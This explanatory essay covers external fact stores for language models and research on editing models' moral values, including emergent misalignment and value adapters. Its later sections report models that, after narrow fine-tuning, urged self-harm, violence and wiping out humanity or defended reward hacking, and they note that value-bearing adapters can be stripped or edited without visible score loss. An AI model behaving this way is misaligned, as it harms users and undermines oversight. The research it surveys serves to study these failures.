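The conflict arises because the model learned the old fact before anyone gave it a search system. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep such facts out of the weights in the first place. Their limited memory language model (LMLM) learns during pretraining to ask a database for them:

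1. **Mark the facts.** GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents, writing each as an entity, a relation and a value. After filtering out the worst annotations, the researchers train a smaller model on the rest and use it to mark the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
2. **Build the database.** The marked facts become 54.6 million entries. One for the prime minister would look like (United Kingdom, prime minister) → Keir Starmer.
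3. **Insert lookups.** The researchers put each lookup into the text just before the fact, as in "The prime minister is [United Kingdom, prime minister → Keir Starmer] Keir Starmer."
4. **Train without the answers.** The model learns to predict this text, but the values inside the lookups don't count towards its loss.
5. **Use the database.** When the finished model writes a lookup, the system finds the entry that matches it best, inserts the value and lets the model continue. If no entry is similar enough, the lookup fails.

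The loss in step 4 is

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where m_t is 0 for the tokens of a looked-up value and 1 for all others. The model does have to predict the lookup itself, so it learns when to ask and what to ask for.

The name still appears in the ordinary text after the lookup, where it does count towards the loss, but by then the model can copy it. Suppose an ordinary model gives "Starmer" a probability of 1%. Its loss on that token is 4.6, and training pushes it to memorise the name. A model that has just read "Starmer" in a lookup might give it 99%. Its loss would then be 0.01, so training would barely push it to memorise the name.

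Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 382 million parameters. The table compares the largest of these with the much larger Llama 2 7B and with an ordinary model trained on the same text. The first column gives the share of statements in generated biographies that a reference source supports. The second column covers completing factual sentences, and the third covers answering questions about little-known subjects.

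| Model | Biographies | Sentences | Little-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382M | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM, 382M | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| LMLM, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

With its database, the small model nearly matched a model 18 times its size on the first two tests and easily beat it on the third. The small model did about as well as the ordinary model on five tests of general language understanding. Moving more of the marked facts into the database improved factual precision without hurting language understanding. This is encouraging for Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core, at least for facts that fit this format.

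The researchers tested deletion on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using the invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. They deleted the database entries for 5% of these authors and did no further training. The model then passed TOFU's statistical test for forgetting, and its other abilities were unaffected. In the same comparison, using the unlearning method NPO caused some loss of general ability.

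Invented authors are an easier case than Starmer, whose name appears all over the internet. Whenever the annotating model misses a mention of him, training stores the fact in the weights as usual. The third row of the table suggests that the weights still stored a fair number of facts. With the database off, the LMLM still completed 38.5% of the sentences, though some can be guessed from their wording. Its biographies were only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model's. The database clearly adds facts, but there is weaker evidence that this training keeps them out of the weights.

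### Dropping the fixed format

Many facts don't fit into an entity, a relation and a value. The reasons for Starmer's resignation, for example, would take at least a sentence. A lookup can also fail because the model writes "head of government" when the database has "prime minister". *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets each entry hold any short piece of text from a document, stored under a vector instead of a written label. When the model needs a fact, it writes a single marker. The system uses the model's internal vector at that marker as the query and returns the text stored under the closest vector.

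The model has to learn vectors that make this search work. For each marked fact, a smaller model writes a question that the fact answers. Let f be the main model's vector at the fact and q its vector at the end of the question. Alongside ordinary prediction, training minimises

−log [exp(f · q / τ) / Σ_k exp(f · q_k / τ)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the batch and τ controls how heavily the closest ones count. This pulls f towards its own question and away from the others. Two differently worded mentions of the prime minister should end up close together, because they answer similar questions.

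Feldman and colleagues compared this model with a rebuilt version of the original LMLM. All the models in the table have about 360 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA has general knowledge questions, PopQA has questions about little-known subjects, and SimpleQA has deliberately difficult factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | Sentences | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
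| Ordinary | 7.5% | 16.2% | 0.3% | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| Original LMLM, rebuilt | 15.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% | 47.4% | 22.9% |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4% | 46.5% | 21.2% | 47.4% | 34.2% |
| Co-LMLM, store off | 6.0% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 27.4% | 18.7% |

The free format helped a great deal on questions and biographies. A version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, although those models presumably answered from their weights. It averaged 55.1% on the language tests, and an ordinary model trained on the same text averaged 55.0%. The comparison with the original LMLM is less certain, because the original paper reported around 50% on PopQA, nearly twice the rebuilt version's score. The gap may be partly because answers that appear only in the looked-up text don't count in the newer test.

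With the store off, Co-LMLM completed far fewer sentences than the ordinary model, so this training seems to keep some facts out of the weights. The two scored about the same on PopQA, but the ordinary model had learned few of those facts. Co-LMLM's biography score was higher than the ordinary model's even without the store, but that test measures the share of statements that are correct, so a model can do well by being vague.

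Co-LMLM rarely fails to use a correct answer once it has retrieved it. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the web-trained version got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of these cases, failed to look up the answer in 12, and retrieved the right answer without using it in only one. When asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, it retrieved Bob Woodward, but the question meant a different book with the same title. On the full set of 1,399 questions, forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

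An editor can read the entries, and each is linked to its source document. But the store has a separate entry for each marked mention of a fact, or 240 million entries for Wikipedia alone. To change the prime minister from Starmer to Burnham, she would have to find every entry that gives Starmer as the current prime minister. She would also have to leave unchanged the many entries that name him correctly because the surrounding sentences are about 2025.

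### Lookup tables inside the network

DeepSeek's Engram also looks things up, but it retrieves learned vectors instead of text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*) designed it to save work in the early layers, where an ordinary model gradually assembles names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from their tokens. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, which at "Wales" are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". A fixed formula converts each sequence into row numbers in several large tables of vectors, which the model learned in pretraining.

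The same words can mean different things in different contexts, so a gate controls how much of the memory enters the network. The model computes two vectors, k and v, from the retrieved rows, and adds αv to its own vector h after some light processing. The size of the gate is

α = σ(h · k / √d)

where the model first rescales h and k, d is their length, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the memory doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0.

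The main Engram model had 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the tables. It scored 60.4% on MMLU and 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while a mixture of experts of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 57.4% and 50.9%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the early layers, which no longer have to assemble common phrases.

When the researchers switched the tables off, the model kept only 29–44% of its score on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. This resembles the partial separation that Merullo and colleagues found in ordinary weights, but here the designers know which parameters to switch off. Some of the loss may come from running the model without the tables, which never happened in training.

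Nobody can read these entries as facts, because each row is a list of numbers and unrelated phrases can share a row. The tables are also organised by word sequence, so the model uses the same rows for "United Kingdom" in sentences about the prime minister, the weather and the railways.

It is still possible to edit them. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, start much as ROME does, by searching for a change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer. They use several wordings of the fact, since "Britain" and "United Kingdom" activate different rows. They then divide the change among the rows, with larger penalties for changing rows that the model uses often. For one wording that uses two rows, the method picks the changes u₁ and u₂ that minimise

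‖u₁ + u₂ − b‖² + λ₁‖u₁‖² + λ₂‖u₂‖²

where b is the total change needed. Suppose the row for "United Kingdom" has a penalty of 1 and the row for a rarer three-word phrase has a penalty of 0.1. The common row then receives a twelfth of b and the rare one ten-twelfths, which leaves most sentences about the country nearly unaffected. The full method solves for all the facts and wordings together.

Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has a similar memory. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the method succeeded on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of rephrased ones. The best competing method succeeded on 67.1% of the rephrased prompts. The score for unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. About 2% of the rephrased prompts used none of the changed rows, and these accounted for half of the failures on rephrased prompts.

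The edits also worked on questions that require a chain of facts, if the model wrote out its reasoning. On MQuAKE, the edited model was then nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method, but without written reasoning it did about as well as fine-tuning. Written reasoning helps because once the model has written "United Kingdom" as a step towards the answer about Stonehenge, those words activate the edited rows. Recent models with this kind of memory include DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so the method could soon matter in practice. But it doesn't change the rest of the network, including anything there that favours Starmer.

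Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) organises learned memory by how common the knowledge is. A small main model always runs, and for each text the system adds one block of extra parameters from each of four levels. The levels contain 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 blocks, in order, so the model uses 4 of nearly 70,000 blocks at a time.

Training updates a block at the deepest level 65,536 times less often than the main model, and always with similar texts, so a rare fact is more likely to survive there, as in memorization sinks. Common knowledge tends to collect in the upper levels. The blocks consist of ordinary trained parameters, so an editor can't read them or find a particular fact in one. Replacing a whole block would be more practical, but it would also replace everything else in the block.

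### Keeping changeable facts out of the router

Lu and colleagues combine learned memories with a written store. Their system, Mixture-of-Memories, has a frozen language model and two trained memory networks, and a router sets how much weight each of the three gets for every token. New facts go into a separate list of questions and answers that the router doesn't control.

Lu and colleagues kept the list of facts outside the router's control because a router trains before anyone has written the new facts. The list is empty or nearly so at that point, so the router learns not to use it, and filling the list later doesn't change that. When they put a full list under the router's control, scores on three sets of questions rose by only 0.75 to 1.23 points, compared with 7.87 to 8.86 points when the same list was outside the router.

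Outside the router, the system searches the list once for each question and finds the best match. A small classifier, the gate, then decides whether to trust it. If it does, the probability of each next token is

P = 0.2 · P_model + 0.8 · P_list

where P_list is 1 for the next token of the stored answer and 0 for everything else. "Burnham" then gets at least 80%, however strongly the weights favour "Starmer", so the system always copies the stored answer when it picks the likeliest token. If the gate rejects the match, the list has no effect.

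In separate tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the researchers wrote 200 facts that the system had been getting wrong into an empty list. Accuracy on questions about those facts rose from 0.5% to 100% with Llama and 99.5% with Mistral. Of 400 answers that should have stayed the same, one changed: the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* went from 2017 to "May 11, 2018". The test questions matched the stored ones word for word, so the results don't show how the system handles other wordings. A larger list would also contain more near matches for the gate to accept by mistake.

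The system can only give the stored answer as its whole reply. This works when a user asks who the prime minister is. But if the user asks for a letter to the prime minister, the system must either reply "Andy Burnham" or ignore the stored answer and address the letter to Starmer.

### What stays in the weights

A model must keep some knowledge in its weights to be able to use an external store. In an earlier version of the LMLM paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) illustrate the division with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. The date, the town and his mother's name go into the database, while the weights keep the general knowledge that he had a mother who gave birth to him at some place and time.

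The weights would need to include what a prime minister is and that only one person holds the office at a time. Facts and word meanings are hard to separate here. To understand "Downing Street denied the report", a model has to know that "Downing Street" means the prime minister's office, which is both a fact about Britain and a meaning of the phrase.

Background knowledge also affects what a model looks up. In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to plan searches without answering from memory. In one example, the question is "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?" The plan is to find out who the chief executive is, check whether it is Musk, and only then use his starting date and today's date to work out the length of time. To write it, a model has to know that X Corp. is a company, that companies change their chief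 executives, and that a question can rest on a false assumption. Asked how long Starmer has been prime minister, a model without that background might look up when he took office and count the days to the present without checking whether he is still in office.

Training the model on search plans helped, but the system still got most questions wrong. On 111 very difficult search questions, the model answered 2 correctly from its weights, 7 when prompted to plan its searches and 12 after training. The training taught it to look up facts but did not remove any already stored in its weights.

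### The prime minister in an outside store

Suppose an editor changes the entry for the British prime minister in an LMLM's database from Starmer to Burnham. Locality is easy because the entry for the president of France doesn't change. A lookup could still retrieve the wrong entry, but that could also have happened before the edit.

The model will use the new name if it looks the name up. It should do so when a user asks who the prime minister is, but it may not when drafting a letter to Downing Street, where the user hasn't asked for a fact. Co-LMLM missed some lookups even on direct questions. The editor should also add a dated entry for Starmer's time in office.

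The old answer is gone only if it never reached the weights. With RAG, the weights still contain everything they did before. An LMLM's weights should contain less, but Co-LMLM falls back on its weights when it finds no close match in the store. If an editor deletes the entry without replacing it, the model may therefore guess, and it could still answer "Starmer".

Later training doesn't change the entry itself, although it could make the model less likely to look things up. In Co-LMLM, the labels in the store are the model's own internal vectors. Fine-tuning changes the vectors that the model produces but not the ones already stored, so the two may stop matching. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The original LMLM writes its queries as text and uses a separate model to match them, so its labels stay valid.

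The hardest test is updating the facts that follow from the change. Other entries may still give Starmer as leader of the Labour Party or his wife as the prime minister's spouse. If the database is readable, the editor can search for his name and correct those entries, which she can't do with weights. But some of the facts that follow were never stored. If a user asks who chairs the cabinet, the model should get from its weights that the prime minister does, then look up who the prime minister is. It may instead look for an entry on the cabinet's chair, find none and take the name from its weights too. The editor could add that entry, but she can't list every question whose answer depends on who is prime minister.

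## Whether values can be replaced like facts

An editor who wants to replace one of a model's values, such as its attitude to cheating, first has to decide what to change. It might be a judgement the model outputs, such as completing "Cheating on an exam shows" with "dishonesty". It might be a disposition to act, such as whether the model exaggerates a user's share of the work when writing a group project report. Or it might be a weighting that affects many decisions, such as how much honesty matters relative to kindness.

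Suppose a model chose between options by giving each one a score:

score(option) = Σ w_v · s_v(option)

Here s_v is how well the option does by value v, and w_v is how much that value counts. Telling a friend that his novel is bad might score 1 for honesty and −1 for kindness, and false praise might score the reverse. If honesty has a weight of 2 and kindness a weight of 1, telling the truth totals 1 and false praise totals −1, so the model tells the truth. Swapping the weights reverses this choice and other close choices between the two values, although false praise still scores −1 for honesty. Changing the honesty score of false praise affects only decisions about false praise. Nobody has shown that language models calculate anything this tidy, but the formula helps distinguish what different experiments change.

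What a model says can also differ from how it behaves. Jose and Stastny trained models on synthetic documents, and those models defended reward hacking as acceptable. But this didn't protect them from becoming misaligned when they later learned to cheat.

### The 1973 revision

Reference works contain judgements too. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until December 1973, when the association's trustees voted to remove it, though they kept a narrower diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation. In a referendum the next year, 58% of the members who voted upheld the decision. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, argued that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs a person's ability to function. This is a standard for deciding what is wrong with a person, so the trustees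 couldn't change the classification without also changing a judgement.

Suppose a language model was trained on text from before 1973, when the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders. A good editing method could change the model's answer to "Is homosexuality a mental disorder?" and the facts that follow from it. The model's attitude toward homosexuality would largely remain, because it also learned that attitude from sermons, court reports, newspaper columns and jokes, most of which never mention the manual. If a worried father asked what to do about his gay son, the model might still recommend a psychiatrist. Replacing the manual in an external database that the model consults would also leave the attitude largely unchanged.

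### Editing moral judgements one at a time

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested whether methods for editing facts also work on moral judgements. GPT-4 wrote 30 general actions for each of four ethical theories, which focus on rules, caring relationships, character and consequences. It then wrote ten specific versions of each action, which gave 1,200 edits. Each edit replaces an ordinary judgement with an unusual one. For example, in one edit, cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

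They applied the edits to GPT-2 XL, then reworded either the action ("bending the rules during an exam") or the verb that links it to the judgement ("exemplifies" for "demonstrates"). The table shows how often the new judgement was the model's top prediction. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory, and IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt.

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
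|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Ripa and Davies infer from the adapter's lead that moral reasoning may be more widely distributed across a model's weights than factual knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it has no factual edits made under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues also found that LoRA adapters teach facts well when trained properly. Ripa and Davies themselves give a simpler explanation for ROME's low score. The subject of each edit is the action, so rewording the action removes the words that trigger the edit.

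A moral judgement may be harder than a fact to edit through one phrase, even if the model stores it compactly, because it has to apply to acts that nobody has listed. Edited models in the RippleEdits tests did well when a question used another name for the same subject. The early layers probably map "Britain" and "United Kingdom" to the same country, but no single entity connects the many ways of describing a dishonest act.

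GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and was not trained as an assistant, so the study measures the one word the model produces after a short phrase, not its advice or conduct. A model that completes the sentence with "creativity" might still discourage a student from cheating. Some of the edits also barely involve morality. One replaces the claim that funding wildlife conservation "protects biodiversity" with the claim that it "protects tourism", and both can be true.

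The test of locality is weak too. Ripa and Davies chose ten related actions for each edit, to which the original judgement should still apply. The usual measure gave every method the same score, so they compared the probabilities of the judgement words before and after editing. The average difference was below 0.003 for every method. But a word such as "irresponsibility" may have a tiny probability both before and after editing, and the difference would then be small even if the model's judgement of the action had changed. The results therefore don't show whether a model edited to call cheating creative also judges fraud more favourably.

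### Different kinds of good

How a model represents good and bad partly determines whether changing one judgement also changes others. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, treat a value as a scale on which a model can place anything, much like size or temperature. They examined the scales for moral goodness, correct grammar and price.

The researchers started with 17 actions ranging from very wrong, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very virtuous, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote each one in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, each sentence mentioned an object in the background, such as a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega. When people rated the first set for grammar and morality, the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.05.

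Many models did not keep grammar separate from morality. Their grammar ratings correlated with moral ratings, at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77. It gave 9.29 to an equally correct sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its price ratings were worse, with a correlation of 0.73 with people's moral ratings and only about 0.3 with actual prices. The private models tested rated grammar well, but some of them gave objects lower ratings when they appeared beside a wrongdoing. In the other direction, bad grammar and low prices hardly affected the moral ratings.

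The formula for superposition shows how this could happen. If the directions for moral and grammatical value have a cosine of 0.4, a sentence with a true grammar score of 8 and a moral score of −8 will have a measured grammar score of 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 4.8. These scales overlapped substantially in almost all the models whose activations Cho and colleagues could examine.

They then intervened on the moral direction while the model gave its ratings. If f is that direction, with length 1, and x is the vector at some word, they replaced x with

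x − 2(f · x)f

which reverses the moral component and leaves the rest alone. In Qwen, doing this at the best layer raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. The grammar ratings improved as well. The moral ratings got worse, as expected, and their correlation with people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Ratings of animals' sizes and other neutral qualities did not change.

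Because of this overlap, an editor who changes how a model judges cruelty could also change how it values watches. A list of related facts would not predict this failure of locality. Cho and colleagues don't recommend suppressing moral information to fix it, because that might damage other things. They found the overlap in models before and after assistant training, and suspect that it begins with the word "good", which people apply to deeds, meals and sentences. Their tests cover only ratings, so they don't show whether the overlap affects what a model does.

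### How far one edit spreads

An edit to a fact has failed if it also changes unrelated answers. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents this spread from one answer to others as a way to change a model's ethics. The researchers assembled 1,001 moral scenarios from ten datasets and made two kinds of edit. One changes what the model would do in a situation, such as whether it would share the credit when discussing a group project. The other changes how it judges an act that someone else describes.

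ROME and a form of fine-tuning worked well on the targeted scenarios in open models, whether the goal was better or worse behaviour. Private models don't expose their weights, so Huang and colleagues could only put the new behaviour in the prompt. Prompting worked much better for good behaviour than for bad, and newer models with strong reasoning resisted the harmful instructions more.

They then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. Its accuracy on everyday social norms, clear moral choices and ambiguous dilemmas shifted in the direction of the edit. Edits to actions and to judgements affected the other scenarios about equally. In separate tests grouped by ethical theory, judgements about justice and virtue were the easiest to change and those about duties the hardest.

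A harmful ROME edit hardly changed Llama 3 8B's general abilities. The model answered 61.8% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly after the edit, compared with 62.2% before, and its score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.2% to 84.6%. Huang and colleagues also report about 99.6% on school mathematics both before and after, but this is far above what the model normally scores, so the test may not have worked properly.

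"Accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset's labels. In one ambiguous case, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and refusal is labeled the good action. A model that changes its answer may have become worse, or it may have moved from one defensible position to another. The spread also conflicts with the formal goal Huang and colleagues set for their edits, that the model behave as before on everything outside the edit. By that standard, the edits changed the model's values because they failed to stay local.

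### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned from the code's purpose as well as the code itself. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it with bad medical advice,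 risky financial tips and even unpopular tastes in music.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues list several explanations in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Training may strengthen a bad character the model could already imitate, or it may teach the model what kind of intention or situation the data implies. Alternatively, something in the training process may favour broad changes over narrow ones. They consider the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

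*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports the idea that the character exists before harmful training. Nadaf ran the same response through Qwen2.5 14B twice before any such training, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because only the prompt differed, the difference in the response's activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. These differences lay along largely the same few directions in four unrelated subjects, including code.

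Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations at every step. This replaces each activation vector x with x − UUᵀx, where the columns of U are the directions. Ordinary training made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. Removing the directions during training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

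Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the idea of an evil character explains too little. They ran the original model on the training examples and on hundreds of test questions, and measured how far each question's activations were from the training average. After training, models gave more harmful answers to the nearer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A researcher can therefore predict before training which questions the misconduct will spread to most. When a prompt told models to act evil, the harmfulness of their answers had no consistent relation to distance.

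The format of the data mattered as much as its content. The same material produced about half as much misalignment when Li and colleagues presented it as code instead of advice or conversation. They also compared the directions in which different datasets had moved one model, Olmo 3.1 32B. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found after that training cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found after training on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

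These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf also found that three separately trained models had moved in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found close agreement. Training could act through a character the model already had, with a question's similarity to the training data determining whether that character appears. Cho and colleagues suggest another cause, that bad training shifts several overlapping value scales together, but they haven't tested it yet.

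The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct before and after. If r is the share of answers showing some misconduct before training and r′ the share afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect general damage, since the model also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8's score may be low because the LoRA adapters didn't reach the mechanism that most of its layers use instead of ordinary attention.

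The standard test can also miss the change. Eight models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the original eight questions, but their discrimination rose by an average of 0.18. Small features of the data, such as response length, can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. When lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

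### Adjusting a trait

If a trait follows a few directions in the model's activations, a developer might be able to turn it up or down without changing anything else. Nadaf tried this by adding the reckless directions to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

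Turning the trait down was harder. Removing the directions from a model already trained on bad advice eliminated only about a third of its misalignment. Removing them during training prevented all of it, but the model also failed to learn the reckless advice in the training data. This would suit a developer who wanted neither, but it doesn't show that she could teach a model a narrow habit while preventing broader misalignment.

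Changing the weights after training did worst. In one test, Nadaf cleared the directions from the matrices that write to the activations, but making the model misbehave again took no harder a push than before. When he extracted the directions from the edited model in the same way, about 97% of what he found lay in the space he had cleared. All of these results come from one model, and the edits tested only one way of translating the directions into weights. But they resemble the results for facts, where an edit can change an answer and leave the old association in place.

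### Values as adapters

*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) offers the best evidence so far that a developer can swap a model's values like parts. It uses 12,000 dilemmas, each a conflict between two of three values (honesty, justice and respect for people's autonomy). In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. With a LoRA adapter trained on 3,200 dilemmas, small Llama models learned to favour one value of a pair without any instruction in the prompt. They made the intended choice in over 98% of new dilemmas and over 90% of 60 written by people.

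Agarwal and Choudhury edited the weights directly to reverse a preference without training on its opposite. Subtracting the adapter's change from the original model produced garbage, because the adapter had also taught the model to answer in the required form. Suppose the change is (1, 1), where the first number represents the ability to answer in that form and the second represents a preference for honesty over justice. Subtracting it gives (−1, −1), which reverses both, but the aim is (1, −1), which keeps the ability and reverses only the preference.

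They estimated the first part, m, from two adapters trained on opposite sides of another conflict, such as justice against autonomy. Averaging the two cancels their preferences and keeps what they share. They then removed m's direction from the original change to get the preference alone, p, and built the new model from the base weights θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + γ₁m − γ₂p

The amounts γ₁ and γ₂ were chosen by testing different settings on separate dilemmas. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the result was at least 97% as accurate as direct training, except for honesty against justice in Hindi, where it was 85% as accurate.

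A model that puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should put honesty above autonomy, but combining the two preferences by adding the adapters' weight changes gave nearly random choices. The adapters may have learned a rule for each kind of conflict instead of a weight for each value in the scoring formula, or adding weight changes may be too crude a way to combine preferences. All the tests offered two labelled options, so they don't show how the models would handle a request in which nobody had pointed out the conflict.

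The main argument for making values replaceable is that people disagree and norms change. A model with one fixed set of values applies its developer's choices to everyone. Ripa and Davies suggest switching adapters while a model runs, to suit different ethical outlooks. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each basic human value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, so that a system can tailor its answers to an individual user. Its test scenarios set 132 pairs of values against each other, and both sides are meant to be defensible.

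Prompting would be simpler but is less dependable. In English, telling GPT-5 mini to put honesty above justice raised its share of honest choices from 56.8% to 85.8%, but in Hindi the same instruction lowered it from 64.5% to 61.8%. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly finds that some of a model's values shift easily while others can't be shifted by prompting, and recommends choosing the method to suit each value.

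Value adapters are often harder to keep apart than adapters for separate documents. A well-chosen router can avoid using a virology adapter on tax questions. But honesty and kindness both bear on the decision about the friend's novel, so their adapters have to work together on the inputs where the two values conflict.

### What an adapter would leave out

The strongest objection to replacing a model's values is that they are connected to everything else it knows. Philosophers call concepts such as cruelty and generosity "thick" because they describe and evaluate at the same time. One CounterMoral edit relabels paying for an item someone left behind as "interference" instead of "generosity". A person who came to see it that way would also think differently about what the other shopper wanted, when help is welcome and what strangers owe each other. An adapter trained on choices between labelled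 options could change which option the model picks without changing any of these related beliefs.

A defender can reply that the base model has already learned what honesty is, so an adapter only has to change its priority. The success of the small Llama models on dilemmas written by people gives this some support. But the reply is strongest where people agree on what each value requires and disagree only about which comes first. In 1973, psychiatrists disagreed about whether homosexuality was a disorder at all, and a different ranking of health against autonomy would not have settled that.

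The essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes a hypothetical developer who scrambles everything a chatbot knows about poisonous mushrooms to stop it from helping people find them. If the chatbot had the goal of getting people poisoned, it could still exaggerate the benefits of wild mushrooms, dismiss the precautions or claim that the government had eradicated the dangerous kinds. The goal would remain after the facts were edited, which counts against trying to replace values by replacing knowledge. The example also implies that a goal can survive the loss of many particular facts, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to change the goal by itself.

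If a model's values are easy to change, they are also easy to change for harmful purposes. The edits by Huang and colleagues barely affected general test scores, so a company that downloaded an altered model might not notice anything wrong. Removable parts let a developer withhold a module of dangerous knowledge, but they make misuse easier in one respect. If the values that restrain the model are stored in an adapter, anyone with the weights can delete it.

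A developer could try to build some values firmly into the base model and let users replace only the rest. She would then need to know that replacing a permitted value doesn't change the protected ones, and the results on entangled scales and emergent misalignment give her little reason to assume this. The values that resist prompting may also not be the ones she would choose to protect. For example, a model trained mostly on text from before 1973 might strongly resist prompts to change its view of homosexuality.
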